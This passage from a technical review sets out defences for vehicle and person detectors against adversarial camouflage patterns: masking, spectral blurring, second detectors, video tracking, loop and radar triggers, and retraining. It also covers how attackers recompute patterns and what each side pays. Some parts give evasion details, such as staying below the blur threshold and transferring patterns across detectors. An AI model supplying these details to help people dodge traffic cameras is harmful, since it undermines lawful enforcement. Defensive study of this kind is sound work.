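Another family of defences looks for the suspicious part of a picture and removes it before detection. This works best when the pattern is small. *CertMask* (2025) sets out the geometry in one dimension. A mask that starts at $x$ and has width $M$ completely covers a patch with centre $C$ and radius $r$ if and only if

$$x+r\ \le\ C\ \le\ x+M-r$$

A mask can completely cover an adversarial patch in an image only if it is at least as wide as the patch. On a car 150 pixels long, a 50-pixel mask can cover a 40-pixel sticker and leave 100 pixels of the car visible. If the pattern runs the whole length of the car, any mask that covers the pattern also covers the car.

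Larger patches weaken other defences too. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence that limits unusually strong responses inside the detector. Against patches of the usual size, it kept AP50 above 53%, compared with 37% without it. When the patches were 1.5 times as wide and the attacker had recomputed them for the defended detector, the defence gave no significant benefit.

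Blurring the suspicious area is gentler than blacking it out, since some of the object's outline may survive. The spectral method of Zhang and colleagues does this by measuring how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. For a block of four grey values, $a$ and $b$ above $c$ and $d$, it computes

$$F=\tfrac12\sqrt{(b+d-a-c)^2+(c+d-a-b)^2+(a+d-b-c)^2}$$

The method averages $F$ over neighbouring blocks, blurs areas where the average exceeds 0.17, and repeats this at coarser scales. A plain panel gives 0, so it is not blurred. A chequerboard of black (0) and white (1) pixels gives 1 and is blurred, but one of two similar greys, 0.45 and 0.55, gives only 0.1 and is left unchanged. The method therefore works better against high-contrast patterns than low-contrast ones, and an attacker who knows the threshold can design a pattern that stays below it.

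At very coarse scales, the method may flag the car itself as a suspicious pattern and blur it away. Zhang and colleagues reduce that risk by running the detector on four versions of each picture, one of them unblurred, and combining the boxes. This raises processing time from 23 to 57 milliseconds per picture, which might be too slow for a small computer beside a camera.

Simple filters did little against a pattern that covered a whole car. In simulations by Lyu and colleagues, heavily smoothing the images raised average precision for the patterned car only from 19% to 28%. Strong JPEG compression helped the attacker by lowering it to 11%.

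Even if the detector misses a camouflaged vehicle, software could flag any large area of strange texture on the road and keep the picture. Woo and Lee recommend looking for abnormal patterns on vehicle surfaces but did not test the idea. Delivery vans, buses with advertisements and decorated cars would raise false alarms. If 2% of cars are multicoloured, as in the Paraná pictures, flagging them all would pick out 2,000 of every 100,000 cars. That is too many for a person to check, but an operator could store "patterned" as a searchable label, as it could for cars with a roof rack.

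### Second detectors, more frames and other sensors

With two detectors, a system can keep a picture if either one finds a car. If they miss the car in shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of pictures, then

$$P(\text{both miss})\ \le\ \min(m_1,m_2)$$

however closely their errors are related. YOLOv5 missed the wrapped Peugeot in 17% of pictures and RT-DETR in 2.5%, so the pair would have missed it in at most 2.5%. That bound follows from the measured rates, although Di and colleagues did not test the detectors as a pair.

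Which detector an operator adds matters more than how many they run. In the multi-weather test by Zhou and colleagues, YOLOX had an AP50 of 61% on the car with the RAUCA pattern. Deformable DETR scored 29%, about the same as YOLOv3, which the pattern targeted, so adding Deformable DETR might have helped little. A second detector also adds its own false detections and can double the computing needed for each image.

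The camera already records video, so the operator gets further chances to detect a car with little extra effort. Phute and colleagues found that every published pattern they tested lost some of its effect when they varied the weather and moved the camera continuously. If the detector finds the car in some frames, a tracker could accept lower-confidence detections where the car is likely to appear in the next ones. Woo and Lee also suggest checking that detections are consistent over time, but they did not test this.

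A sensor that doesn't depend on visible colour could notice the car however its owner has painted it. A road loop is a coil of wire under the surface that forms part of an electrical circuit with frequency

$$f=\frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{LC}}$$

The metal of a passing car lowers the inductance of a loop trigger's coil, which raises the circuit's frequency. A radar trigger detects radio waves that bounce off the car's body. Vinyl film should make almost no difference to either trigger, but this is an argument from physics, as nobody seems to have published a test of a patterned car against them.

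Infrared cameras are a less certain defence. A thermal camera doesn't register printed colours, but aluminium stickers hid the two Mercedes from one. Wei and colleagues also list attacks on lidar, which measures distance with lasers, so switching to another type of sensor doesn't guarantee protection.

A loop or radar shows that a vehicle passed but not which one, so it is mainly useful for checking the camera software. If 100,000 vehicles cross a loop in a day and the detector misses 1% of them for ordinary reasons, the system would set aside about 1,000 pictures, and a patterned car that the detector missed would be among them. A slower model or a person could check those pictures, and the ones that show cars would be useful for retraining. Operators would have to dig up the road to install each loop, or buy a radar unit for each camera, and then have the pictures checked.

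### What happens when the attacker recomputes the pattern

An attacker can answer a better detector by computing a new pattern against it. Zhang and colleagues measured how much difference this makes in tests of their spectral method. They ran the defences on existing videos, supplied by the AdvTexture and AdvCaT teams, of people in clothes with patterns made for an undefended Faster R-CNN. Separately, they rendered people in patterns recomputed for each defence. One of the defences, Jedi, paints over areas with unusually random pixels. The table gives AP50 in per cent.

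| Defence | Old AdvTexture | New AdvTexture | Old AdvCaT | New AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| Jedi | 80.4 | 2.3 | 92.9 | 0.7 |
| Spectral method | 85.9 | 15.9 | 19.0 | 4.7 |
| Adversarial training | 99.0 | 29.1 | 100 | 39.6 |
| Both of the last two | 100 | 70.1 | 100 | 54.6 |

Adversarial training made the old clothes almost useless as a disguise, even though the detector had never trained on them. Recomputing the patterns restored much of the attack's effectiveness. The difference between filming and rendering can't explain the change for AdvTexture, because the undefended detector scored 0.2% on both versions.

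One new pattern can defeat several defences. Zhang and colleagues (2025) computed a pattern for a shirt and trousers against a group of defended detectors and had the clothes made. The clothes hid the wearer from the undefended detector in 96% of pictures and from each of nine defended detectors in more than 64%. None of the nine used PBCAT or the spectral method. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* applies the same approach to detectors of different designs, which weakens the case for relying on a second detector.

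All these recomputed patterns require access to the defended model, or at least to several like it, but a driver would have only a surrogate. When Li and colleagues took three detectors trained with PBCAT and tested patches made for one on the others, AP50 stayed between 60% and 83%, compared with 56% to 78% when they tested patches on the detector they were made for. An attacker who guessed the operator's training method would therefore still gain something, but less than one who had the model.

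### What each side pays

The operator can spread the cost of one retrained detector over every camera, while each driver has to pay for a new wrap.

| Step | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computing a pattern | About 20 hours on one data-centre GPU | Measured by Lyu and colleagues |
| Wrapping one car | From about $2,000 | Price given by Yeghiazaryan and colleagues |
| Training a PBCAT detector | 44 hours on eight consumer GPUs | Measured by Li and colleagues |
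| Sending it to the cameras | Small for each camera | Reasoning |
| Collecting pictures and testing the update | Unknown | Not measured |

At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the training run costs about $700. If 100 drivers have the old pattern, replacing their wraps costs at least $200,000. Staff time would cost the operator far more than computing, but the operator's total cost hardly grows with the number of wrapped cars.

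Making the attack easier to compute doesn't change this much, because drivers would still need the film and someone to fit it. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* reduces the time needed to prepare the attack for a new car model. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* reports that a pattern computed for an SUV still worked on a sports car and a minibus, so some drivers might not need to compute their own.

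The comparison assumes that the operator thinks a response is worthwhile. If retraining made the detector miss an extra 0.5% of plain cars, a camera network that records 100,000 cars a day would miss another 500 a day in order to detect perhaps a handful of patterned ones. An operator might reasonably leave the detector alone and search for the few patterned cars by eye. A pattern could then keep fooling the detector because hardly anyone uses it, but that rarity also makes the car easiest to pick out.

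Nobody has tested on real cars what happens when an operator retrains a detector, a driver buys a new wrap and the operator retrains again. The clothing tests cover one round, and the attacker could check each new pattern against the defended model. A driver gets no such feedback and may keep using a wrap for months after an update has made it useless. The operator can also run the new detector on stored pictures. If the system keeps them for 30 days, a pattern has to work against every detector the operator adopts in the 30 days after the car drives past.
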